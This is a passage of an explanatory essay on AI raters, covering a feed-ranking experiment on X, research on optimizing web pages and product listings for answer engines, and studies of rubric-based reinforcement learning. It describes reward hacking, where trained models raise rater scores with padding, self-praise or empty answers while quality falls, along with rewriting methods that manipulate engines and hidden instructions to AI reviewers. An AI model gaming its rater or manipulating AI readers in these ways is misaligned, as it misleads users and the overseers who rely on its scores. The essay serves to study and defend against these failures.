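But individual choice works poorly when the harm falls on somebody else. People who enjoy posts about how stupid the other party's supporters are have little reason to choose to see fewer of those posts, and the supporters have no say. Many users may also never change the settings, in which case whoever picks the default decides for them.

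Moving a post down can also come close to removing it. Jia told Northeastern University that the team on the X experiment avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship. Yet the system moved a flagged post down by its position multiplied by its score and by ten, so a post in third place with a score of 5 would drop 150 places. The median participant viewed only 94 posts a day. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience. This made the experiment more reliable, but a platform could also move posts down in this way without most people realising.

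Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise that platforms or governments could use such a system to impose values on people. The council faces this problem because it would be ranking comments about its own plan. If its rubric rewards a "constructive" tone, comments from the residents who most object to the plan may end up at the bottom. A panel of residents with different views should choose the default ranking. The council should publish the rubric and let anyone switch to seeing the newest comments first.

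### What a week can't show

Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the effects on X will last. They could fade once people get used to a calmer feed, or grow over several months.

The experiment also could show almost nothing about how moving posts down affects the people who write them. X has a vast number of users, and only a few hundred had flagged posts moved down in their feeds, so no author would have noticed the loss of readers or had a reason to write differently. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* makes a similar point about an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which could not capture how ranking algorithms change what people post.

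If a platform used the scores to rank everyone's feed, authors would have a reason to change how they write. Some might write less hostile posts, which would make the benefit larger than the experiment suggests. Others might find hostile wording that the rater doesn't flag. To find out which happens, a platform would have to introduce the ranking for everyone in some communities but not in others, tell authors about it, and wait several months. It would then need to survey readers again, because the scores alone can't show whether posts have become less hostile or only less likely to be flagged.

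## When people write for the AI rater

Website owners already have a reason to write for an AI rater, unlike the writers in the experiment on X. When someone asks ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews which walking boots to buy, the system writes an answer from a few web pages and cites some of them. A shop the answer leaves out may lose the sale.

Researchers call these systems answer engines or generative engines. Most work in two steps. A search system retrieves a short list of pages that match the question. A language model then reads them, writes the answer and chooses which page to cite for each sentence. In a shopping assistant, it chooses the order of the products. The model is an AI rater in this second step, although there is no public rubric for what it should reward. Its choices are worth money. *Scoring Without the Engine* (Bajemon and Rochet, 2026) cites evidence that AI summaries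 in search results divert traffic from the sites they draw on. That makes the remaining visitors, and the citations that bring them, more valuable.

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means editing content so that generative engines cite or recommend it more. *GEO*, a 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, introduced the term.

### The first edits

Aggarwal and colleagues needed a way to measure how prominent a page is in an answer. Their main measure is the position-adjusted word count, which Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, write roughly as follows for an answer with N sentences:

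visibility = sum over sentences of (words in sentence i × page's share of its citations × exp(−i ÷ (N − 1)))

Suppose an answer about boots has three sentences of 20 words. The first cites the shoe shop, the second cites the shop and a chain store, and the third cites only the chain store. The position weights are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. The shop gets 20 × 0.61 + 10 × 0.37 = 15.9, and the chain store gets 10 × 0.37 + 20 × 0.22 = 8.1. Because earlier sentences count more, the shop's share is 66%, even though each page supports the same number of words.

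This measures how much of the answer is based on a page. That share can rise because the page became more useful or because its new wording happens to suit the model.

The 2024 study tested nine edits. Adding quotations raised visibility by 42.6%, adding statistics by 32.8% and citing sources by 27.7%, while stuffing the page with keywords lowered it by 8.8%. With five pages per question, the average page has a 20% share, so a 42.6% gain would raise it to 28.5%.

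Three later studies tried the same edits with newer engines, on questions from the same collection, GEO-Bench. One is *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025).

| Edit | Published in 2024 | Wu and colleagues, Gemini | Sourirajan and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | Bajemon and Rochet, ten engine families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
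| Quotations | +43% | +19% | +10% | no gain |
| Statistics | +33% | +2% | +15% | no gain |
| Citing sources | +28% | +10% | +8% | no gain |

The last column differs partly because Bajemon and Rochet used a different method. The other two teams had a language model rewrite the page and compared the result with the original. Bajemon and Rochet inserted a standard block of quotations or statistics, then compared the page with one that had neutral filler of the same length. This removes any benefit from extra length or general polishing. But a standard block may not suit the page, so a well-chosen quotation might still help.

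A quotation from a boot repairer would also help the reader, but only if it were real; an invented one would mislead her. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier evaluations measured only visibility, so they can't distinguish these cases. Sourirajan and colleagues also had a language model score faithfulness to the original source. Adding quotations lowered that score from 8.29 to 5.08, even though the rewriting instructions prohibited invented quotations. The score doesn't distinguish fabricated quotations from true ones that the original lacked, but a drop that large is a good reason to check whether the added quotations are real.

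### Learning what an engine rewards

The first edits were guesses about what an engine would favour. AutoGEO, the system built by Wu and colleagues, derives its rules from the engine's behaviour:

1. For each question, it picks the two pages whose visibility in the answer differs most.
2. A language model explains why one page did better, and summarises the explanation.
3. The model merges thousands of these summaries into a list of rules and drops the vague ones.
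4. A language model rewrites pages to follow the rules.

One rule is to cover all the key aspects of a topic. Others depend on the type of question. For commercial questions, for example, one rule is to give step-by-step instructions or clear recommendations. On research questions, a page's share of the answer from a Gemini engine rose from 20% to 44% after rewriting.

Many of these rules would also suit a human reader. Wu and colleagues did more than most to check for harm, testing whether the engine's whole answer got worse when one of its five sources had been rewritten. With Gemini, answers to research questions scored slightly higher for clarity (62.0, up from 60.1) and insight (53.8, up from 51.1). With Claude 3 Haiku, those scores also rose, but precision, one of two measures of the answer's faithfulness, fell from 96.5 to 85.0. Precision with Claude also fell for general questions,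 though it rose for commercial ones. The paper's conclusion that the gains did not reduce factual accuracy is therefore too strong.

Readers want a good answer more than they want a page to be highly visible, but the test doesn't involve readers or the page itself. The rewritten page might be worse for someone who clicks through to it. Sourirajan and colleagues found that AutoGEO's rewrites were on average 2.2 times as long as the originals. The extra length could add useful detail, or it could make simple facts, such as opening hours, slower to find.

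### One rewriting strategy for many products

Success is simpler to measure in shopping, where it is the product's place in a list. For *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) collected 13,746 requests for product advice from a Reddit forum about durable goods and matched each with ten Amazon listings. Five language models served as engines and ranked the listings. For 2,000 requests, the researchers rewrote one randomly chosen listing and measured how many places it moved. The rewriter never saw the request, because a real seller can't know what shoppers will ask.

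The usual tips did badly. Rewriting a listing in a confident, authoritative tone lowered its rank on all five engines, by 1.4 places on GPT-5 and by 0.07 on Llama. An advertising style lowered it by 1.2 to 2.3 places. Only four of the fifteen hand-written prompts did at least slightly better on average than a prompt that simply asked for a description a language model would rank higher.

The researchers then had a language model repeatedly revise each of the fifteen prompts, using the average change in rank on several engines as feedback. The prompts started out very different, but nearly all ended up asking for factual, easily scanned text with keywords that match what buyers are likely to want. Bagga and colleagues describe this as a shared strategy that transfers across products and engines.

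The convergence is interesting, but the gains are small. The best revised prompts moved a product up by about 0.3 places out of ten, averaged over the engines. GPT-5 and Claude had no part in the revision, so they are the fairest test of whether the gains transfer. On GPT-5, 11 of the 15 revised prompts still left products ranked slightly lower than their original listings did, and the same was true of 10 prompts on Claude. The improvement that transferred came mostly from repairing bad prompts. Changing the rewriting model mattered more. When GPT-5 rewrote the listings using the simple one-sentence request, products rose 0.56 places on average.

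Three volunteers compared 100 of the rewrites with the original listings and rated their faithfulness at 91 out of 100 on average, with no rating below 77. This is the best check on the edits in any of these studies, although it covers only one of the fifteen prompts. As Bagga and colleagues acknowledge, the check doesn't show that shoppers got better recommendations. One way to test that would be to look at which requests the product rises for. If a clearer listing says that the boots have a narrow fit, they should move up for shoppers with narrow feet and down for those with wide ones. If the boots move up for everyone, the rewrite has probably made the engine rank them higher without making them easier to judge.

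### Clarity and confidence

Writing for an answer engine arguably helps everyone. A page that states its prices, names its sources and puts the main point first is easier for both people and models to use. If engines reward this, owners of vague pages have a reason to improve them. Shortening a page may also help both. When Sourirajan and colleagues asked for shorter text, pages shrank by half, and their visibility rose by 17% on one engine and 4% on another. Their faithfulness score fell only from 8.29 to 7.99.

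An authoritative tone is different, because a shop can write "the definitive boot for wet weather" without learning anything about the boot. If that raises the shop's visibility, the whole gain is score bias. The effect seems to vary between engines. In Wu and colleagues' test, an authoritative tone raised a page's share of Gemini's answers by about 14%, whereas in *E-GEO* it lowered products' ranks. Shopping may be a special case, or the engines in *E-GEO* may have penalized confident wording because their instructions told them to mark down manipulative descriptions.

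Many edits fall between these two. Adding statistics helps readers if the figures are correct and relevant, but an engine that doesn't check them will reward false figures just as much. The same edit can therefore raise quality on one page and bias on another, so someone has to check both the added content and the engine's response.

### When rivals also optimize

In the studies so far, researchers change one page and leave its rivals alone, but the pages' shares of an answer add up to 100%. If one of five pages goes from 20% to 33%, the other four fall to about 17% on average. If all five then use the same method equally well, each returns to 20%, and their owners have paid for rewrites that gain them no share and help readers only if they make the pages better.

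Some methods keep searching for better ways to rewrite a page. *AgenticGEO* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps an archive of rewriting strategies that differ in instructions, constraints, reasoning steps, format and tone. A language model creates new strategies by altering existing ones, and the archive keeps those that do well or are unusual. Testing every strategy on the engine would take many queries, so the researchers train a small model to predict how the engine would respond. For each page, this model chooses up to three strategies to apply in turn.

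The method achieved 98% of its best result with only 700 tests on the real engine. This is the kind of trial and error Christiano worried about, and it needed so few real tests because one AI rater could imitate another. Yuan and colleagues used an automatic score to measure how similar the rewrites were in meaning to the originals. They conclude that no information was lost, but such a score is a poor check on individual facts. A rewrite that changed a shop's closing time from five to seven would still score as very similar to the original.

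Sourirajan and colleagues, who work at the bank Capital One, tested what happens when competing pages are optimized too. For each question, they rewrote zero to four of the other pages, then tried combinations of 15 edits on the remaining one. They used the results to train a small model that reads all five pages and recommends a combination. With no optimized rivals, its recommendations raised a page's share from 20.0% to 32.6% on gpt-oss-120b. Its performance fell by 11.4% between no optimized rivals and four, a slower decline than for any other method. With four optimized rivals, pages with a single edit did worse than an unedited page does when nobody optimizes. An unedited page's share also fell, to 18.0% on average across all the levels of competition.

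An owner who would rather leave an accurate page alone is therefore under pressure to rewrite it. In this study, the combinations that raised visibility the most also lowered the faithfulness score from 8.29 to 4.90, below every other method in that comparison. A score for covering key points rose from 6.60 to 7.48. Sourirajan and colleagues call this an expected trade-off, and argue that faithfulness may have fallen partly because the rewrites added true information that the original lacked. They didn't check how much of the added information was true, so the result doesn't yet support their hope that such methods will make trustworthy content more visible.

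### How comparable are the gains?

Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 36%, and Yuan and colleagues report 46%. These figures have different baselines, so the higher one doesn't show that Yuan and colleagues' method works better. The 46% is relative to unedited pages. From the results in Wu and colleagues' paper, the 36% appears to be the average gain of their two models over the best of the older edits. Compared with unedited pages, their stronger model gained about 94% on Gemini.

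That doesn't make AutoGEO the winner either, because its results vary so much between tests. These all use GEO-Bench:

| AutoGEO tested by | Engine | Share before | Share after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19.4% | 34.9% | 80% |
| Sourirajan and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 20.0% | 27.2% | 36% |
| Sourirajan and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 20.2% | 23.9% | 18% |
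| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 19.2% | 22.8% | 19% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | 20.2% | 23.7% | 17% |

The two teams that used Llama got nearly the same gain, so the engine probably explains much of the variation. The rules may explain some of it too. Wu and colleagues found that AutoGEO works best with rules learned from the same engine, and competing teams had no special reason to tune AutoGEO well.

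In *Humanity's Last Choice*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) propose a common standard for such evaluations. They point out that one method may be allowed only to append a short text while another can rewrite the whole page, so a larger gain can come from more freedom to edit rather than from a better method. Their standard would describe each edit by where it changes the source, what it does there and which signal it targets, such as authority or evidence. It would also require separate results for the change in visibility, the change in how well the engine does the user's task, and the share of edits that followed the rules.

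None of the four optimization studies reports all three fully:

| Study | Visibility | User's task | Check on the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Share of the answer | Quality of the answer | Key points kept, as part of training the smaller model |
| Bagga and colleagues | Place in a list of ten | Not measured | Volunteers rated 100 rewrites |
| Yuan and colleagues | Share of the answer | Not measured | Automatic similarity score |
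| Sourirajan and colleagues | Share of the answer | Coverage of key points | Faithfulness score, which fell sharply |

They also give the rewriter different information. *AgenticGEO* includes the question and *E-GEO* doesn't, while the competitor-aware method uses both the question and the rival pages. A shop has one page for all its visitors, so it may not be able to benefit from tailoring the page to a single question.

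Wen and colleagues present no experiments, and nobody has yet shown that different people would classify the same edit the same way. But their second requirement is the most useful part of the proposal. They want evidence about the user's task that doesn't depend on the edited page, such as verified facts about the products. Researchers could then tell whether people were getting better boots or the descriptions had merely improved.

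### When the rater assesses people

A shop can test many versions of its page, but a job applicant usually gets one attempt and has to guess what will score well. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse studied such guesses through a series of experiments in *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025). People who thought an AI would assess them emphasised their analytical qualities and played down their intuition and emotions, compared with people who expected a human assessor. They did so because they believed that AI gives more weight to analytical qualities.

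The belief that AI raters favor analysis can distort an assessment even if the rater has no such preference. Suppose a care home's AI rater scores applicants from 0 to 10 for warmth and for analytical skill, then adds the two scores. One applicant deserves a 9 for warmth and a 5 for analysis, a total of 14. She expects the AI to favor analysis, so she replaces a story about calming a frightened resident with a paragraph about managing rotas. Her application now gets a 5 for warmth and a 6 for analysis, a total of 11. She loses to an applicant who wrote as he would have for a person and got the 12 he deserved, with a 6 for each.

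The care home would miss this problem if it used the usual check of having people score the same applications without seeing the AI's scores. Those people would also give her an 11, because her application no longer contains evidence of her warmth. To detect the problem, the care home would have to compare applications from people who expect an AI rater with applications from people who expect a human one, ideally after randomly assigning which rater each applicant expects.

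The care home could instead publish its rubric. This would correct the applicant's mistake but also tell everyone else what to claim. If all the applicants then have a chatbot add a story about calming a frightened resident, the care home can no longer use the stories to tell them apart, much like five web pages with the same edits. An interview about the details would be harder to prepare for, as New York University found when it examined students on their own projects.

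Researchers face the same temptation if they expect reviewers of their papers to rely on language models. Some changes they might make, such as stating early what the paper adds to earlier work, would help any reader, but others would only make the results sound more certain. Some researchers have gone further and hidden instructions to AI readers in their papers. The International Conference on Machine Learning said in 2025 that this is scientific misconduct when the aim is a favourable review. A conference can enforce a rule against hidden text more easily than one against overconfident abstracts, because reviewers have always had to judge whether the evidence justifies the tone.

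### A warning to the engine

Answer engines can also be defended against manipulation. Bagga and colleagues tried a simple defence, adding a clause to the engine's instructions that told it to mark down manipulative descriptions and list them as questionable. They then rewrote listings in 14 manipulative ways, including invented reviews, fake awards and claims that rival products disappoint.

The more often the engines flagged a type of manipulation, the worse listings that used it tended to do in the ranking. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most types, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama flagged fewer. Listings full of superlatives and guarantees did especially badly. All five engines flagged every one, and GPT-5 moved them down 4.1 places on average.

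The researchers also tested what a persistent manipulator could achieve. They had a language model revise some of the rewriting prompts over six rounds so that the listings would rank well without being flagged. After the revisions, fewer than 8% of the listings rewritten with the superlatives prompt were flagged on any engine, and they gained 0.5 places on GPT-5. By then the instruction to use superlatives was gone, and the revised prompts called for careful, factual prose in a "neutral and trustworthy tone".

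Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with this warning in place, sellers gain by improving their content rather than by manipulation. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that obvious exaggeration doesn't help them. Every engine in the test had the warning, so part of the effect may come from engines ranking hype lower even without it. The test also measured ranks and flags, not whether the revised listings were true. "The sole lasts for 2,000 miles" sounds equally neutral whether the maker measured it or made it up, and an engine given only the listing can't tell which.

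### A score that is hard to inflate

Bajemon and Rochet rate a page from 0 to 100 with a fixed formula instead of a language model. The formula uses 11 features, such as the density of statistics, quotable statements and named sources. Anyone can rerun it and get the same result, and it doesn't change when a company updates a model. Bajemon and Rochet work for TW3 Partners, which uses a version of the score in its own product.

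To discourage stuffing, the formula takes the square root of each feature before adding them up:

contribution = weight × 100 × √(feature ÷ 100)

Raising a page's statistics feature from 0 to 4 earns 20 points before weighting. Raising it from 0 to 16 takes four times as many statistics but earns only 40 points. For a feature that starts at zero, making k times the edit brings at most √k times the gain, so adding eight times as many statistics earns at most 2.8 times as many points. Without the square root, it could earn eight times as many.

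In tests on 500 pages, adding quotations, statistics or sources raised a page's score by at most about 6 points. One dose of quotations raised it by 6.1 points, but eight doses raised it by only 3.5, partly because the extra text lowered other features. Heavy keyword stuffing lowered the score by 13 points. The square-root rule is a mathematical guarantee about one feature at a time, while the 6-point limit is only what Bajemon and Rochet observed with the attacks they tried.

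But the score is calculated without the question, so it always ranks two pages in the same order. If the shoe shop's page is best for people who want to buy boots and a cobbler's page is best for people who want to mend them, the score will be wrong for one group. Its rank correlation with the pages that engines cited was only about 0.11, while an off-the-shelf model that compared each page with the question reached 0.39.

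The score also fails to detect unfamiliar kinds of spam. When Bajemon and Rochet inserted spam links, scattered keywords through the text or padded pages with boilerplate, the score separated those pages from harmless ones no better than chance. A simple count of repeated words detected the spam links and scattered keywords fairly well, and also beat the score on ordinary keyword stuffing. The researchers therefore recommend using the score alongside standard spam filters, as a measure of general quality rather than a prediction of what an engine will cite.

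Even in that role, the score counts features of the text whether or not they are genuine. A shop that invents a customer's praise for its boots earns as many points as one that quotes a real customer in the same words. The square root reduces the points the shop gains from a second invented quotation, but the first still earns full points.

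## When AI systems are trained on the scores

A developer who trains a language model on an AI rater's scores tries tens of thousands of answers, and after each batch a program changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A shop that rewrites its page for an answer engine may try a few dozen versions, so training has far more chances to hit on a fault in the rater.

Developers don't need an AI rater when a task has an answer key, because a program can check the final answer to a maths problem or run tests on code. But the council might want a chatbot to answer "I work nights, so how would closing the street affect me?", which has no answer key. A good reply has to be accurate, relevant and short enough to read, and many replies would qualify. People could grade the replies, but even a small training run with 300 rounds of 256 replies produces 76,800, which would take 3,840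 hours to grade at three minutes each.

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, an AI rater scores the chatbot's answers. Each question has a rubric, often written by another model, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well on it.

### One round of training

Suppose the rubric for the night worker's question gives 3 points for naming the night bus's new route, 2 for the nearest stop, 1 for saying whom to contact, and 4 for not promising anything that is missing from the council's plan. One round then works like this:

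1. The model writes several replies to the question.
2. The AI rater decides whether each reply meets each criterion.
3. A program divides the points each reply earned by the 10 available.
4. The program subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage.
5. The program adjusts the model so that replies with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

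| Reply | Criteria met | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Route, stop, no false promise | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| B | Route, stop, contact | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | Stop, no false promise | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | Route | 0.3 | −1.41 |

This method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and the 2026 training experiments below all use it or a close variant. In the five steps, only the rater can check the replies against the council's plan. If the rater overlooks the false promise in B, B scores 1.0 and the model learns most from that reply.

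Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximize:

average score − β × average of ln(reply's probability under the trained model ÷ its probability under the starting model)

Both averages are over replies that the trained model writes. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05 and one reply scores 0.23 points higher than another, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the first reply relative to the second by about 100. Halving β raises that factor to about 10,000.

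The penalty limits how far a model can exploit a faulty rater. But it applies to all drift, so it also holds back a model that is learning to name the right bus stop.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied prolonged training of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their scores came from a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people would prefer. As training continued, these scores kept rising, while a better measure of quality rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a training score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

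Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same curve with rubrics in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the rater. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions, using rubrics written by doctors. Claude costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford to use it only for these checks.

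Claude's score and GPT-4o-mini's score both rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then declined while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

Claude may also have graded some answers wrongly. If it were always too strict by the same amount, the whole curve would be lower but would not turn downwards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors could have changed as the answers changed. Still, the answers themselves suggest a real decline. Late in training they were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in the science experiment every one ran to the length limit.

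### When the rater gives credit wrongly

A model can raise its rubric score without giving better answers if the rater credits criteria the answers don't meet, or if the answers meet every criterion but are bad in ways the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B rating its answers. To find the rater's mistakes, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the same answers. They looked at the criteria the training rater had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that all three other models rejected.

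| | GPT-4o-mini as rater | GPT-OSS-120B as rater |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three models before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| The same, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that all three rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| The same, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A noisy rater changes its verdicts from one check to the next, so some wrong credits would appear even without any learning. The rise in wrong credits is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than their level. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving until the end of training.

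Raters gave credit wrongly in three ways, each about equally common. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited something not stated in the answer, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both models.

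It is hard to tell when a model starts to exploit a particular bias in ordinary training, because raters have many biases at once and nobody observes true quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias. They added 0.5 to Qwen3.5-27B's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on the adjusted scores and also tracked the scores without the bonus.

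The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. The table shows when this began and how the feature was related to success in the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
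| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

The model was slower to exploit features that were rare in successful answers. This makes sense, because training on good answers also reinforces the features that tend to come with them. In the council's comments, length was at first a weak but real sign of thought, which would make it easy for training to inflate. But six runs with one small model can't establish a general rule.

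Exploiting the bonus for self-praise also made the model less capable. Its HealthBench score was 42.8 at the start. Training without the bonus raised it to 47.4, while training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1.

A general test might not have revealed the problem. After training on instructions, the self-praising model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where an AI rater compares answers, while the model trained without the bonus scored 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's rater also favored the habits some models picked up.

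### When the rubric leaves something out

To see what the rubrics missed, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the better rater, and had their three strong models compare its answers from before and after training. With the rubric, the three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%.

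On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 points for completeness but got worse by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and less than 9% to criteria about being correct or avoiding something. Listing the facts a medical answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of "include" criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly. The answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

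This evidence is correlational, and the researchers ran each training setup only once. The verdicts without a rubric also come from AI raters, which have their own biases. A stronger test would be to give more weight to criteria about errors, retrain the model and check whether its answers still get worse.

A rubric can also reward a mistake directly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions that the supplied documents could not answer and had them write rubrics. One question required a single percentage for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents reported no prevention trials and gave no such figure. One model's rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that there were no trials. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100, and an honest answer scored 36.

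The researchers then had a strong model write answers designed to exploit each rubric. On 150 such questions, 8% to 26% of the rubrics scored an unsupported answer at least as highly as an honest one, depending on which of 11 models had written the rubrics. These rates depend heavily on the model that checks for unsupported claims. Given the same answers and scores for one set of 45 rubrics, three versions of the checker gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76%. The study involved no training, so it shows which rubrics a model could exploit, but not how often training would lead a model to exploit them.

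### Whether a stronger rater is enough

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the stronger rater reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Some drop remained because a stronger rater still applies an incomplete rubric.

A good rater could stay useful for longer if what matters is its own ability rather than its lead over the model in training. If the lead matters, developers will need better raters every time their models improve, and may have none for their best model.

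In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested this on grade-school maths, where the right answers are known. Wang trained two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (a measure of size), using various raters that saw each solution but not the correct answer. In 12 combinations of model and rater, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points on average, although the raters accepted more and more answers wherever the study recorded acceptance rates. With a 1.5-billion-parameter rater, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the share of its answers that the rater accepted rose from 68% to nearly 100%. With a 7-billion-parameter rater from the same family, the smaller model's accuracy was still 33% at the end of training.

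In a planned comparison, a 3-billion-parameter rater scoring a 0.5-billion-parameter model was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a 7-billion-parameter rater scoring a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller rater had the bigger lead in ability over its model, so the result counts against the idea that the rater's lead is what matters. Across all 12 combinations, raters that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69).

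Wang warns that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one rater was smaller than the model in training, so the study provides little evidence about raters supervising more capable models. That rater was about as good at maths as the model it rated, and its results showed no clear effect of the gap.

A rater's size does not reliably indicate its strength either. Three raters with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from different developers, ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the small model's wrong answers.

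Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which of a rater's faults training will exploit first. They multiply how often the starting model writes a certain kind of bad answer by how often the rater accepts it:

expected rewards per step = answers per step × share of that kind × share the rater accepts

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. If 2% of them contain only a stock opening phrase and the rater accepts 60% of those, about 3.1 earn a reward. If 0.5% contain only a symbol and the rater accepts 90% of those, about 1.2 earn one. The model will probably learn to exploit the stock phrase first, even though the rater accepts the symbol at a higher rate.

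The researchers tested this with seven raters and 14 kinds of empty answer to maths problems. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the formula correctly predicted which fault the model would exploit first. The rater's acceptance rate alone predicted it in 6 of those runs, and the model's habits alone in 2. In four other runs, a rule blocked one kind of empty answer, and the model switched to another every time. The formula correctly predicted the new kind in three of those four runs.

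A rater's accuracy on normal answers was a poor predictor of whether models would exploit it. On hard problems, models exploited a rater with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The smallest rater, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted almost none of the empty answers, and no model exploited it.

These faults might not have appeared in ordinary training. Before the runs, the researchers taught the model to produce empty answers, and without this there was no exploitation within 300 steps. The exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where a model earns few rewards for correct answers, so a wrongly accepted answer stands out more from its group. Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Wang used the penalty for drift, which might have slowed the exploitation.

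The council could still use the formula before training its chatbot. It would collect a few thousand of the chatbot's replies, have people sort the bad ones into types, and measure how often the rater accepts each type. That would be more useful than testing the rater only on typical replies.

### Remedies and what they achieve

Rubric dropout makes the rubric less predictable. In each round, the program leaves out a random selection of criteria, using the same selection for all answers to a question so that their scores stay comparable. As a result, a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the score only some of the time.

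Yang and colleagues compared the average scores Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave over training steps 400 to 600. Dropping about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Results for smaller models were more mixed. In the one experiment where they dropped 60% of the criteria, the score was slightly lower than when they dropped none.

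Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and the program drops each one independently half the time, both are absent only a quarter of the time. Dropping them together removes that reward half the time, and this gave better scores at every model size.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science model trained with dropout peaked at 69.8% and ended near 53%. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have kept 67.5%, much better than continuing with dropout. But it is hard to know when to stop without a better rater.

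Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that comes from the model being trained. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is hidden. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In their main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of when the three strong models' score peaked, while the training rater's score kept rising almost to the end.

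Another approach is to have an AI agent read the training records and look for suspicious changes. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that located the start of exploitation in all six of their runs, with an average error of 20 steps.

Developers can also repair a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that gets full marks, then another revises the rubric to catch the defect. For example, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France will pass an answer that also puts Paris in Asia. After up to seven rounds of this, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired ones.

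Training on the repaired rubrics also gave better results. On a test that adjusts for response length, a 3-billion-parameter model won 24.3% of comparisons after training on repaired rubrics and 18.2% after training on unrepaired ones. Qwen3-4B, which started out stronger, gained less from the repairs, winning 42.4% with them and 41.7% without. The researchers describe these results as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. An AI rater decided the comparisons, and it may share blind spots with the models that repaired the rubrics.

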